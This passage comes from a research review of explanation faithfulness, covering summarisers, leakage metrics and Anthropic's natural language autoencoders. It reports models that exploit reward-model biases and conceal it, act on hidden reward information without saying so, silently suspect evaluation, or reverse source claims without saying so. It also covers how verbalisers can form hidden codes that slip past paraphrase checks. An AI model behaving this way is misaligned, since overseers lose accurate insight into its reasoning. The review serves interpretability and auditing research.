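3. They used reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The summariser tries out different summaries and becomes more likely to write those that earn a higher reward than its default summary. A small share of the stage 2 training continues alongside, so that the summaries stay close to human ones.

The answerer does not change during the third stage. The reward is the ninth root of the product of nine scores:

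| Purpose | What the scores measure |
|---|---|
| Short and relevant | How much shorter the summary is than the paragraphs; how much of its phrasing is new; how many of its words occur in the paragraphs; how many of the question's words it contains |
| Sufficient | How well the answerer's answer matches the correct one; whether the summary contains the correct answer |
| Readable | Whether it is grammatical; whether the summariser itself considers it probable enough; whether it is well formed |

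The paper's definition of the last score rewards repetition and opening pronouns, which is presumably a misprint. The scores are multiplied, so a zero on any of them makes the reward zero. A summary that leaves out the correct answer therefore gets no reward, however accurate and relevant it is.

### Condensed and copied explanations compared

For comparison, Inoue and colleagues trained the same kind of summariser to copy the sentences that annotators had marked as necessary. In the table, compression is the length of the paragraphs divided by the length of the explanation, and F1 measures how well the answers match the correct ones.

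| What the answerer receives | Compression | Judged sufficient | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full paragraphs | 1.0 | not tested | 64.2 |
| Copied sentences | 4.2 | 70.0% | 69.4 |
| Summaries, without stage 3 | 11.2 | 71.5% | 65.6 |
| Summaries, all stages | 12.2 | 72.5% | 67.6 |

The summaries achieve 2.9 times the compression of the copied sentences, but their 2.5-point advantage in sufficiency is much less certain. Crowd workers judged 145 of 200 summaries and 140 of 200 sets of copied sentences to be sufficient, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five workers assessed each explanation, and their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.298, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The results suggest that the summaries are about as sufficient as the copied sentences at a third of the length, but not that they are better.

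Answer F1 was 1.8 points lower with the summaries, which Inoue and colleagues do not consider a significant drop. However, a stronger answerer scored 66.8 with the summaries, 71.5 with the copied sentences and 70.7 with the full paragraphs, so replacing the paragraphs with summaries lowered its score.

Inoue and colleagues suspect that some of the lost accuracy had depended on shortcuts. The original answerer got 27 of the 60 insufficient sets of copied sentences right, but only 17 of the 55 insufficient summaries. Longer excerpts may contain more incidental clues that let it answer correctly without connecting the facts. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a difference of only ten correct answers.

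The advantage of condensing is clearer in explanations made by people. In samples of 100, workers judged 90% of the human-written explanations sufficient, compared with 72% of the sets of sentences that people had marked. All the insufficient sets contained the answer, but they depended on omitted text, such as the name a pronoun referred to. Good condensation fixes this, but SuQA's summariser achieved only a little of that benefit.

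Summarising also introduces errors. In a sample of 30 insufficient summaries, 13 lacked the answer and one contained an invented fact. When the question was which of two games came out first, the summariser dated both to 1996, although one had appeared in 1987. The answerer could not correct this because it was not given the source. Newer models make such errors too. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) used GPT-4 to check long summaries by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model sentence by sentence, and reports that their accuracy to the source was between 79% and 87%.

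### What the answerer's restricted view guarantees

Inoue and colleagues argue that the summary is faithful because the answerer relies on nothing else, as others had argued for highlights. This is not quite true even of the answerer, which also receives the question and has knowledge stored in its weights. If the workers were right that 17 of the correct answers came from insufficient summaries, those answers must have depended partly on something other than the summary.

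Like a selector, the summariser reads the whole input. It can write the answer directly into the summary, so it does not need a code to pass it on. The summary about Charlie Rowe does not show how the summariser arrived at it. The summariser may have traced the role to the film and the film to the novel, or it may have picked out the title of a novel after the words "based on" and then added a sentence to connect it to the question.

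The reward does little to discourage the second route. As an example, I made up this alternative summary: "Charlie Rowe plays Billy Costa in a film based on Northern Lights." It only turns the question into a statement and inserts the answer. But it is five words shorter than SuQA's summary, contains ten of the question's twelve words where SuQA's contains eight, and includes the correct answer, which the answerer should easily find. The crowd workers would probably have called it sufficient too, since they judged whether the text was enough to answer the question. So neither answer accuracy nor the human evaluation can rule out answer leakage.

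The training makes leakage less likely. The human-written explanations steer the summariser towards separate facts, and the answerer does not change in stage 3, so the two models cannot develop a private code together. The published examples also look like evidence. When asked whether Krzysztof Zanussi or Thom Andersen was born first, SuQA gives the years 1939 and 1943 and leaves the comparison to the answerer. A summary can also contain the answer without leaking it, since any evidence that the answer is *Northern Lights* has to mention *Northern Lights*.

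### Changing the source and changing the summary

Inoue and colleagues did not test which route their summariser takes, but their example suggests ways to do so. The first is to replace "Northern Lights" with an invented title everywhere in the source. If the summary still contains "Northern Lights", the title came from the summariser's memory.

A second test changes the connection between the facts. The retrieved paragraphs also describe *Charlie St. Cloud*, a film based on a novel by Ben Sherwood. If we edit the source so that Rowe plays Billy Costa in that film, the summary should lead to Sherwood's novel. If it still leads to *Northern Lights*, the summariser did not use the role to find the film.

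Passing both tests would show that the summary depends on the right parts of the source, but not that it gives the answerer evidence, because a summariser that works out the answer first and then states it would pass too. To tell the difference, we have to test the summary itself. One way is to ask the answerer a related question, such as which film Rowe played Billy Costa in. SuQA's summary contains the answer, but my made-up one does not. Another is to swap the two birth years in the summary about Zanussi and Andersen. If the answer changes, the answerer is comparing the dates; otherwise, it is relying on something else.

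Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the first kind of test on ordinary summaries in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differ only in their main claim, which agrees with what the model believes in one version and contradicts it in the other. Both versions present the claim as the conclusion of a large study. The researchers asked 22 model versions from eight families for a summary and had another language model check whether it reported the claim unchanged. The summary could include a clearly separate disclaimer.

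Every model reported the contradicting claims less accurately, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some of these failures, such as weakening "confirmed" to "claims", are less serious than others for a system like SuQA. On health, science and social bias, where safety training matters most, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarise 46.6% of the contradicting documents, which a user would notice. A 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model reversed the claim without saying so in 46.9% of them, up from 6.2% before it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

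If such a model summarised the source for an answerer, the user would see a summary that fits the answer and gives no sign of the reversal. The summary could accurately show what the answerer relied on and still misrepresent the source. These results come from general summaries by models with safety training, so we cannot infer from them how often SuQA's older, smaller summariser would do this.

In *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, Xu and Durrett (2021) withheld the source instead of altering it. They tested BART, the model family that includes SuQA's summariser. For each word of a summary, they compared the probabilities that the summariser gave to possible next words with and without the source. They also ran a general language model given only the summary so far. On a dataset of short news summaries, the summariser without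 the source and the language model both gave nearly the same probabilities as the summariser with the source for 17.6% of the words.

Many of these were words such as "of" and "the", but they also included "Khan" after "Sadiq". That guess was right, but a summariser that completes names from memory would also write "Khan" if the article were about a different Sadiq. About 70% of the words depended on the source. Xu and Durrett found that their models still worked well when text was missing, but they acknowledge that the full model might produce the same word in another way.

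### Scoring explanations without the leaked answer

These tests examine one summary at a time. To detect leakage across a whole dataset, researchers have tried to measure how much an explanation adds beyond the answer. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) compares each explanation with a "vacuous" one that only restates the question with the answer filled in, like my made-up summary. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the vacuous explanation is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator.

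Let y be the answer, r the explanation and b the vacuous explanation. Chen and colleagues train one evaluator, g, to predict the answer from r and b together, and another, g′, to predict it from b alone. The score is

REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Suppose g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.4 and g gives it 0.8. With natural logarithms, REV is log(0.8 / 0.4) = 0.69, so the explanation provides new support for the answer. A score of zero means the explanation adds nothing to the restatement, and a negative score means it makes the answer less probable.

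Human-written explanations of common-sense answers had an average REV score of 0.79 on one dataset. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the average was only 0.08, because most of the explanations follow a template such as "A implies B". So REV detects explanations that sound complete but contain very little information. It does not measure whether they are true, and it can give a high score to a good argument for a wrong answer.

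Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found that REV misses a cruder kind of leakage, in which the explanation simply says "The answer is True". Their own method aims to score only what remains of an explanation once the leaked answer is disregarded. They do not delete the leaking words, but train an evaluator to ignore them:

1. A small model learns to guess the answer from the explanation alone. The words that influence its guesses most count as possible leaks.
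2. An editing model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, in the way that MiCE edits film reviews. The question and the correct answer stay the same.
3. An evaluator learns from the original and edited explanations together, with a penalty for relying on anything that works in only some of the versions. Since the leaking words now point to different answers, they are no longer useful.

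If x is the question, the score is the average over the test questions of

log p_Φ(y | x, r) − log p_Θ(y | x)

where Φ is this evaluator and Θ is one that sees only the question. Jiang and colleagues tested both methods on yes/no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The two columns use different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Explanation | RORA | REV |
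|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | −0.038 |
| Relevant facts plus "The answer is True" or "False" | 0.119 | 0.145 |
| Only "The answer is True" or "False" | 0.038 | 0.147 |
| Question restated with the answer | 0.043 | −0.005 |

REV scores the restated question near zero, as intended, but it scores the bare answer highest. RORA's score for the facts barely changes when the answer is attached, and it scores both kinds of leak much lower. RORA also agreed better with people's ratings of individual explanations, with a correlation of 0.36 versus 0.05 for REV.

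RORA would be harder to apply to SuQA. In a yes/no question, "True" is separate from the facts about people and horses, so an evaluator can ignore it and still use the evidence. In the summary about Charlie Rowe, the words "Northern Lights" are both the answer and part of the evidence. An evaluator that ignored them could not use the summary to connect the film to a novel.

More importantly, neither method tests faithfulness. Both measure how useful an explanation is to specially trained evaluators, and neither runs the model whose decision is being explained. Jiang and colleagues also gave GPT-4 answers and had it write explanations for them. These explanations scored 0.283 on RORA, more than twice the score of the relevant facts, even though GPT-4 had not chosen the answers.

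### Language models that rewrite their own prompts

SuQA needed a specially trained summariser. By 2023, a general language model could rewrite a text on request. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, used this to stop irrelevant text and users' opinions from influencing answers. The model first rewrites the original prompt x as x′, leaving out the unwanted material, and then answers from x′ alone.

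In one example, a user asked which American actor performs with the band Dogstar and added, "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure." Llama 2 70B agreed and praised the user. After it rewrote the prompt without the user's opinion, it correctly answered Keanu Reeves.

On 200 factual questions with added opinions, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model achieved on the same questions without the opinions. Some of this gain could have come from the second step's instruction to answer without bias, since adding that instruction to the original prompts raised accuracy to 71.7%. But rewriting worked almost as well without the instruction, so the rewrite seems to account for most of the gain.

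Another variant kept the original prompt beside the rewrite, and accuracy fell to 74.5%, probably because the opinion in the original could still influence the answer. This is evidence that a model may not base its answer on a rewrite if it can still see the original. Someone who read only the rewrite would conclude that the opinion had played no part.

When a summary replaces the original input, comparing the model's answers to the two versions works like a deletion test on fluent text. Llama 2 named Depp when the prompt included the opinion and Reeves when it didn't, so the opinion was probably part of the basis for the first answer. As with counterfactual edits, this is less clear if other wording changed too.

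Later systems also clean up the input before a model answers. *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (2025) tested filtering on retrieved texts with a growing share of inappropriate content. In one set of results for the small model Phi-2, response quality fell from 72 to 63 without filtering but stayed between 68 and 73 with it. This suggests the answers followed the filtered text, although a quality score cannot show which parts of the text the model used.

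Other rewrites add material. *CPR* (2025) describes a system in which a small model corrects and paraphrases the user's prompt, then adds background descriptions that it generates. The final answer may therefore depend on a statement the user never made. Highlighting words in the original prompt could not show this, so the user would also need to see the rewritten prompt.

Some evidence suggests that recent models follow their own earlier text even when it is wrong. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares conversations in which a model can see its earlier replies with ones in which the researchers removed them. It gives examples, including some from GPT-5.2, where an error in an earlier reply carries over into a later answer but does not appear when that reply is removed. Claude Opus 4.5 helped find and annotate the examples, and people then checked them. Because the examples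 were selected, they show that such errors can spread, but not how often.

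## Text reconstructed from a model's activations

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for producing a rewrite from a model's internal state instead of its input. Their natural language autoencoders (NLAs) take the activations a model computes as it reads and turn them into a few short passages of English. Nobody has a correct description of an activation to compare these passages with, so the researchers judge a description by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it.

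Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The technical paper is more cautious and acknowledges that the training does not explicitly reward explanations for being faithful.

### From an activation to text and back

Each layer of a language model computes a vector for each token the model reads. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains one of these vectors, h, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call the model under study the target model and build two more models from copies of it.

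The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt containing a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. A scaled copy of h replaces the numbers that would normally represent the placeholder. The verbaliser then writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens.

The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer h came from. It reads z inside another fixed prompt and never sees the original text. A final linear step converts its internal state at the last token into ĥ, an estimate of h. Training tries to make the estimate as close as possible to the original:

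loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the squared distance between the two vectors. Its size depends on how much activations vary in the first place, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that returned h̄ for every explanation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

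Like SuQA's answerer, which needed facts that answered a question, the reconstructor has only a text to work from. It needs information that distinguishes one vector from others, which could be the topic of the input, the likely next word, or something the model is computing.

### Training starts from summaries

Unmodified copies of the target model cannot serve as the verbaliser or the reconstructor. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because its earlier training never included an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text up to that point. They trained the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This training alone usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

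Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries from the texts alone, without seeing the activations. It was prompted to list the four or five features a language model would rely on most to predict the next words, and to focus on what such a model must be "thinking about". For example, its summary of a history of Korea that breaks off in the middle of the name "Joseon" mentions the formal style of a chronicle, the move to the next day's cabinet meeting and the unfinished name. The verbaliser thus learns to imitate guesses, based on the text, about how a model would process it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that this introduces unknown biases and observe that the style of the summaries persists through later training.

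The main stage of training uses no summaries. Each step has three parts:

1. The verbaliser writes explanations for a batch of activations, and the reconstructor turns each explanation into a vector.
2. The reconstructor's weights shift to reduce the squared distance to the original activations. This is ordinary regression, because the correct vector is known.
3. The verbaliser receives a higher reward the smaller the distance is, and becomes more likely to write explanations that earn high rewards. This part uses reinforcement learning, which treats the reconstructor as a fixed judge for the duration of the step.

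A penalty also keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. The FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes longer, and it reaches between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

The rise means that the explanations carry more information about the activations, but that information may not be what the English appears to convey. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started one NLA from ordinary explanations and another from implausible ones. After training, the FVE was 0.70 for the ordinary NLA and 0.68 for the other, but a language model judged 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's claims plausible and only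 0.7% of the other's. The judge may have been too strict, since 7.6% is very low for an ordinary NLA. Still, the two NLAs did almost equally well at reconstruction despite producing very different claims, and most of the difference in the claims came from their starting points.

### Paraphrase as a test for hidden codes

Two networks that train together can develop a private code, as some selectors and predictors did, and the same is a risk here. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers began writing garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

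To check whether their finished NLAs hid information in the choice or order of words, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanations and gave the new versions to the reconstructor. A rewrite that preserved the meaning would destroy such a code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French all lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow during training.

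Removing contradictions from the explanations, or condensing them to two or three sentences, lowered it much more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this because both changes remove information. But the drop from removing contradictions also suggests that some of the contradictory material helps the reconstructor, even though contradictory claims cannot all be true.

Denamganaï ran a similar test on a released NLA for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and had a model from outside the pair write the paraphrases. The median paraphrase moved the reconstructed vector by 2.1% of the angle between it and the reconstruction for a different conversation, while shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. However, one paraphrase in twenty moved it by more than 25%, and nothing in the wording showed which ones would. The outside model was also a version of Qwen 2.5, so it may share some tendencies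 with the pair.

The paraphrase test can also miss false descriptions. Suppose a verbaliser writes that a story contains a mirror whenever the activation encodes a sad ending, even though the story has no mirror, and the reconstructor has learned that "mirror" stands for a sad ending. A careful paraphrase or a French translation would keep the mirror, so the reconstructor would still succeed.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found codes of this kind, in which false statements carry information, in small artificial models. It used stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the true content was always known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. When a separately trained reconstructor replaced the original one, the share of these false statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%,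 while true statements kept their effect. The false wording therefore had a meaning that only the original pair shared. This setup is much simpler than Claude, so the result shows that the method can produce such codes, not that Anthropic's NLAs contain them. Swapping in a second reconstructor would be a better check for them than paraphrasing.

### False claims that barely affect the score

Some claims in NLA explanations are false. One explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", although the prompt contained only the start of a rhyme about a carrot. Another, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations for neighbouring tokens. The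 rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied a deletion test to the explanations, removing one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, it worsened more when they removed true claims than false ones, and more when they removed false claims related to the text than unrelated false ones. These averages are noisy, however, and they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

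Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims in explanations from a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 with false alternatives, instead of deleting them. The explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction, yet only about 2% of the changes lowered the score noticeably. That figure is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction still worked after a paraphrase but failed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that the score depends mainly on the general topic. Many of the details may not have been in the activation at all, since simple classifiers trained to read the activations recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general topic.

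Denamganaï's main experiment, published as a draft in October 2026, compares whole explanations. For each of 40 conversations, he took the activation near the end and the verbaliser's explanation of it. He then ran the reconstructor on this explanation and several rivals, and checked which produced the vector closest to the real activation.

| Rival explanation | How often the original came closer |
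|---|---|
| An explanation of another conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| The same explanation with one claim made false | 60.2% |
| The same explanation with one word swapped mechanically | 48% to 51% |

The 60.2% comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% confidence interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected by chance. In one rival, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright" in a conversation about trademark compliance.

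Geometry explains why a small falsehood barely increases the error. The reconstructed vector already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the vector by 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. If the two were exactly perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem would put the new error at about √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 degrees. The measured increase for rivals with one false claim was also 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased the error by 1.78 degrees, so the score penalized true statements in new words much more than a false statement in almost the same words.

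The 60.2% success rate is a flawed measure of the explanations' reliability because Denamganaï assumes that the original explanation is true, although NLA explanations often contain false details. If the claim he altered was already false, there was no reason for either version to win. Suppose this happened in 40% of the comparisons, and half of those succeeded by chance. The success rate in the others would then be (60.2 − 0.4 × 50) / 0.6, or about 67%, which is better but still poor.

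The other problem is that the test involves no human readers. It measures whether converting an activation to text and back can expose a false claim, which is little help in estimating how many false claims the explanations contain. The test of this conversion is also lenient because it uses the real activation for comparison, which no human reader could interpret. All the claims were about the conversation, so anyone could have checked them by reading it. Denamganaï did not test claims about what the model was planning or why.

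### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that such results follow from the way NLAs are trained. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from text that identifies it, even if the text doesn't correctly describe what the activation does. In their example, an explanation includes the claims that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to identify the state. If so, the reconstruction would be about as good if the claim about softening bad news were removed, or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

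The same could happen with the review of the horror film. Suppose a language model has read it and is about to answer "negative". Two explanations could both describe the text as a negative review of a horror film, with one attributing the verdict to the dull ending and the other to the word "horror". Both would include the topic, the tone and the coming answer, which is most of what a reconstructor would need. They would differ on the basis for the decision, which is the only part that matters for faithfulness.

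Whether the part about causes adds nothing is an empirical question. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that it may change the reconstruction, but point out that the score would then reward the change whether or not the claim is true. They interpret the deletion results the same way. True claims about a text are usually closest to its content, and related falsehoods are closer than unrelated ones, so a reconstructor that responds only to closeness would produce the same ranking.

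To find out whether an explanation describes a cause, someone has to change the state and watch what the target model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the explanation for Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the explanation throughout, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the difference between them,

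Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original),

gave a direction from rabbits to mice. They added it to the model's real activation at the end of the line:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push. When it was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the older Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA for a different layer.

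Steering the model towards mice might make the word "mouse" more likely even if the model had not been planning anything. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. But the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

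They take this as evidence that the explanation captures what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may react as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The state then affects the choice, but that state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or something else.

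Even the weaker reading is useful for judging faithfulness. If information about the reward affects which number the model gives, it belongs to the decision basis, whatever we call the state that holds it. Steering and counterfactual edits share a more serious limitation. Adding something that changes the output does not prove that what was there before caused the original output. Also, the experiment supports only the claim that the researchers edited, not the other sentences in the same explanation.

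### The input, the target model or the verbaliser

An explanation can be correct without revealing anything about the model. If a verbaliser describes a text as being about trademarks, for example, a reader could have learned that from the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if it can be obtained by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested Patchscopes and LIT, two older methods for putting activations into words. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without extra training, while LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations.

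Li and colleagues began with questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. The target model read a text that named the country, and the verbaliser had to answer from the target's activations. For comparison, they gave the text itself to an ordinary copy of the model. The table shows the average share of correct answers across six kinds of fact.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only, no activations |
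|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The activations gave no overall advantage. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. This method did about as well as LIT on most of the questions when it had the activations for every token. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by recovering the input and answering from general knowledge.

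To separate the verbaliser's knowledge from the target model's, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people. When the facts matched what the names suggested, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%. With made-up names and facts, both methods scored zero on all six questions. The verbalisers apparently relied on the names instead of what the target model had learned.

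Then they reversed the arrangement and trained the verbaliser, but not the target, on the made-up facts. LIT answered between 12% and 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the topic. A verbaliser that only described the target's activations should not have been able to give these answers, though some may have been lucky guesses, since each question probably had only a few possible answers.

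An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the target model, so the two usually store the same information. Any detail the verbaliser adds is therefore more likely to be stored in the target too, but it is also harder to tell which model the detail came from.

NLAs also restate some of the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations sometimes quote sentences from the text word for word. They argue that the explanations can't copy the whole text because they are shorter than it. But a summary would be short enough and would also help the reconstructor. Denamganaï describes work by Anurin, who concluded that the released NLAs are largely summarisers. One model's reconstructor could also rebuild activations from explanations written for a different model, although this lost roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The explanations should be much less useful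 to another model's reconstructor if they mainly described how one particular model processes a text.

There is also evidence that NLAs recover information in a model's activations that the model can't report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3 8B to guess the age group of bloggers, the period in which books were written and the native language of people writing in English. They tried 32 wordings of each question, and with almost all of them Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of a few activations than when it read the document.

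That information is privileged by Li and colleagues' definition, but it is still information about the text. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the same attributes much better than Qwen did from the documents alone. Knowing that a model has registered a writer's native language does not tell us whether that affected anything it did.

### Did a misleading hint cause the answer?

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLA explanations reveal what caused an answer. They gave 31 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3 8B. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and asked again. If the answer changed, the mark had influenced it. They then gave a language model the NLA explanation of the activation at the final square and had it classify whether the mark had influenced Qwen's answer.

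Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar series of questions, but they tested whether the explanation correctly described the marks as being on right or wrong options, which is a fact about the text. To be faithful, an explanation has to be right about the model's behavior, such as whether Qwen would have answered differently without the mark.

Scores on this evaluation rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning and then stopped improving. Giving the verbaliser activations from many layers and earlier tokens did not help, although it improved most other scores. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other circumstances. They cite Karvonen and colleagues (2026), who tried to predict whether changing a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. According to Bazzani and Mossing, several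 methods that read activations, including NLAs, did no better in that work than reading the transcript alone.

This is a serious limitation for using NLAs to find the basis of a decision. A single activation might show that the model has noticed the hint and favours an answer, but not whether it would have favoured that answer without the hint. Results on other evaluations got worse with long training. After the early rounds, explanations of mathematics problems mentioned plausible solution methods less often, even as reconstruction continued to improve. The explanations may omit this information because it helps reconstruction too little to be worth including in a short text.

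Bazzani and Mossing had more success in reducing false claims. After the normal 500 rounds, they trained their NLAs for another 50 with an additional reward. A language model checked the explanations against the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. There was little loss elsewhere, except that the NLAs became less sensitive to concepts they had injected into the activations. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and evasive.

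The judge could check only claims that can be verified against the text. Training of this kind does not directly improve claims about what the model was doing with the text, and it could make readers less likely to doubt them. At present, readers can tell that the verbaliser invents things when it quotes words that aren't in the prompt. They would have no such warning if an explanation summarised the prompt accurately but invented the model's motive.

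Dingeto's method, RECAP, trains the target model instead. Extra output layers learn to predict chosen facts from the model's activations, so that these facts remain easy to read later. A separate simple classifier can then check the verbaliser's claims. In a small model with 160 million parameters, the classifier scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. The verbaliser itself still stated the chosen facts correctly less than half the time. The developer also has to choose these facts in advance, which is difficult when the purpose is to discover something unexpected.

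### What auditors gained from NLAs

The best case for NLAs comes from investigations in which researchers used them to form a hypothesis and then checked it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian, and the NLA explanations referred to Russian long before the reply, even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language, and they found such data.

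They also tested NLAs in an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden objective. Its training texts described an invented University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the study listed this as a reward-model preference. An AI agent investigated the model and won if it discovered that the odd behaviours came from knowledge of reward-model biases.

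Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for inspecting activations. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found explanations that attributed this to known biases of reward models. The texts used to train the NLA did not include the invented study.

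But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the audited model, which had learned about the study. Experiments by Li and colleagues show that a verbaliser can report its own knowledge as if it came from the target. In this audit, it might have connected chocolate in a recipe with the study even if the activation had contained nothing about reward models. This could be tested by giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that had never learned about the study. If it still mentioned biased reward models, that information would have come from the verbaliser itself.

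One result suggests that the activations did contribute. NLAs trained on a later layer of the same model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. If the verbaliser were relying only on its memory, its output should depend less on the layer. An auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned hardly needs to separate the two sources, because the verbaliser inherited its knowledge from the audited model. The distinction matters for claiming that the model was using its knowledge of the study when it added the chocolate.

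The scoring also leaves some room for doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports, using an earlier scheme that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had extended to credit evidence from a model's internals, which NLAs provide. The NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. When agents could search only the first-stage training texts, which included the invented study, they often found the study almost immediately, and an NLA gave them no advantage. When they could search the data from all stages, they looked mainly in the later ones, and an NLA helped them win more often.

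Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the explanations pointed to this suspicion in 16% of cases, although Claude never expressed it. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. The signs became rarer or stayed level in all eleven, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

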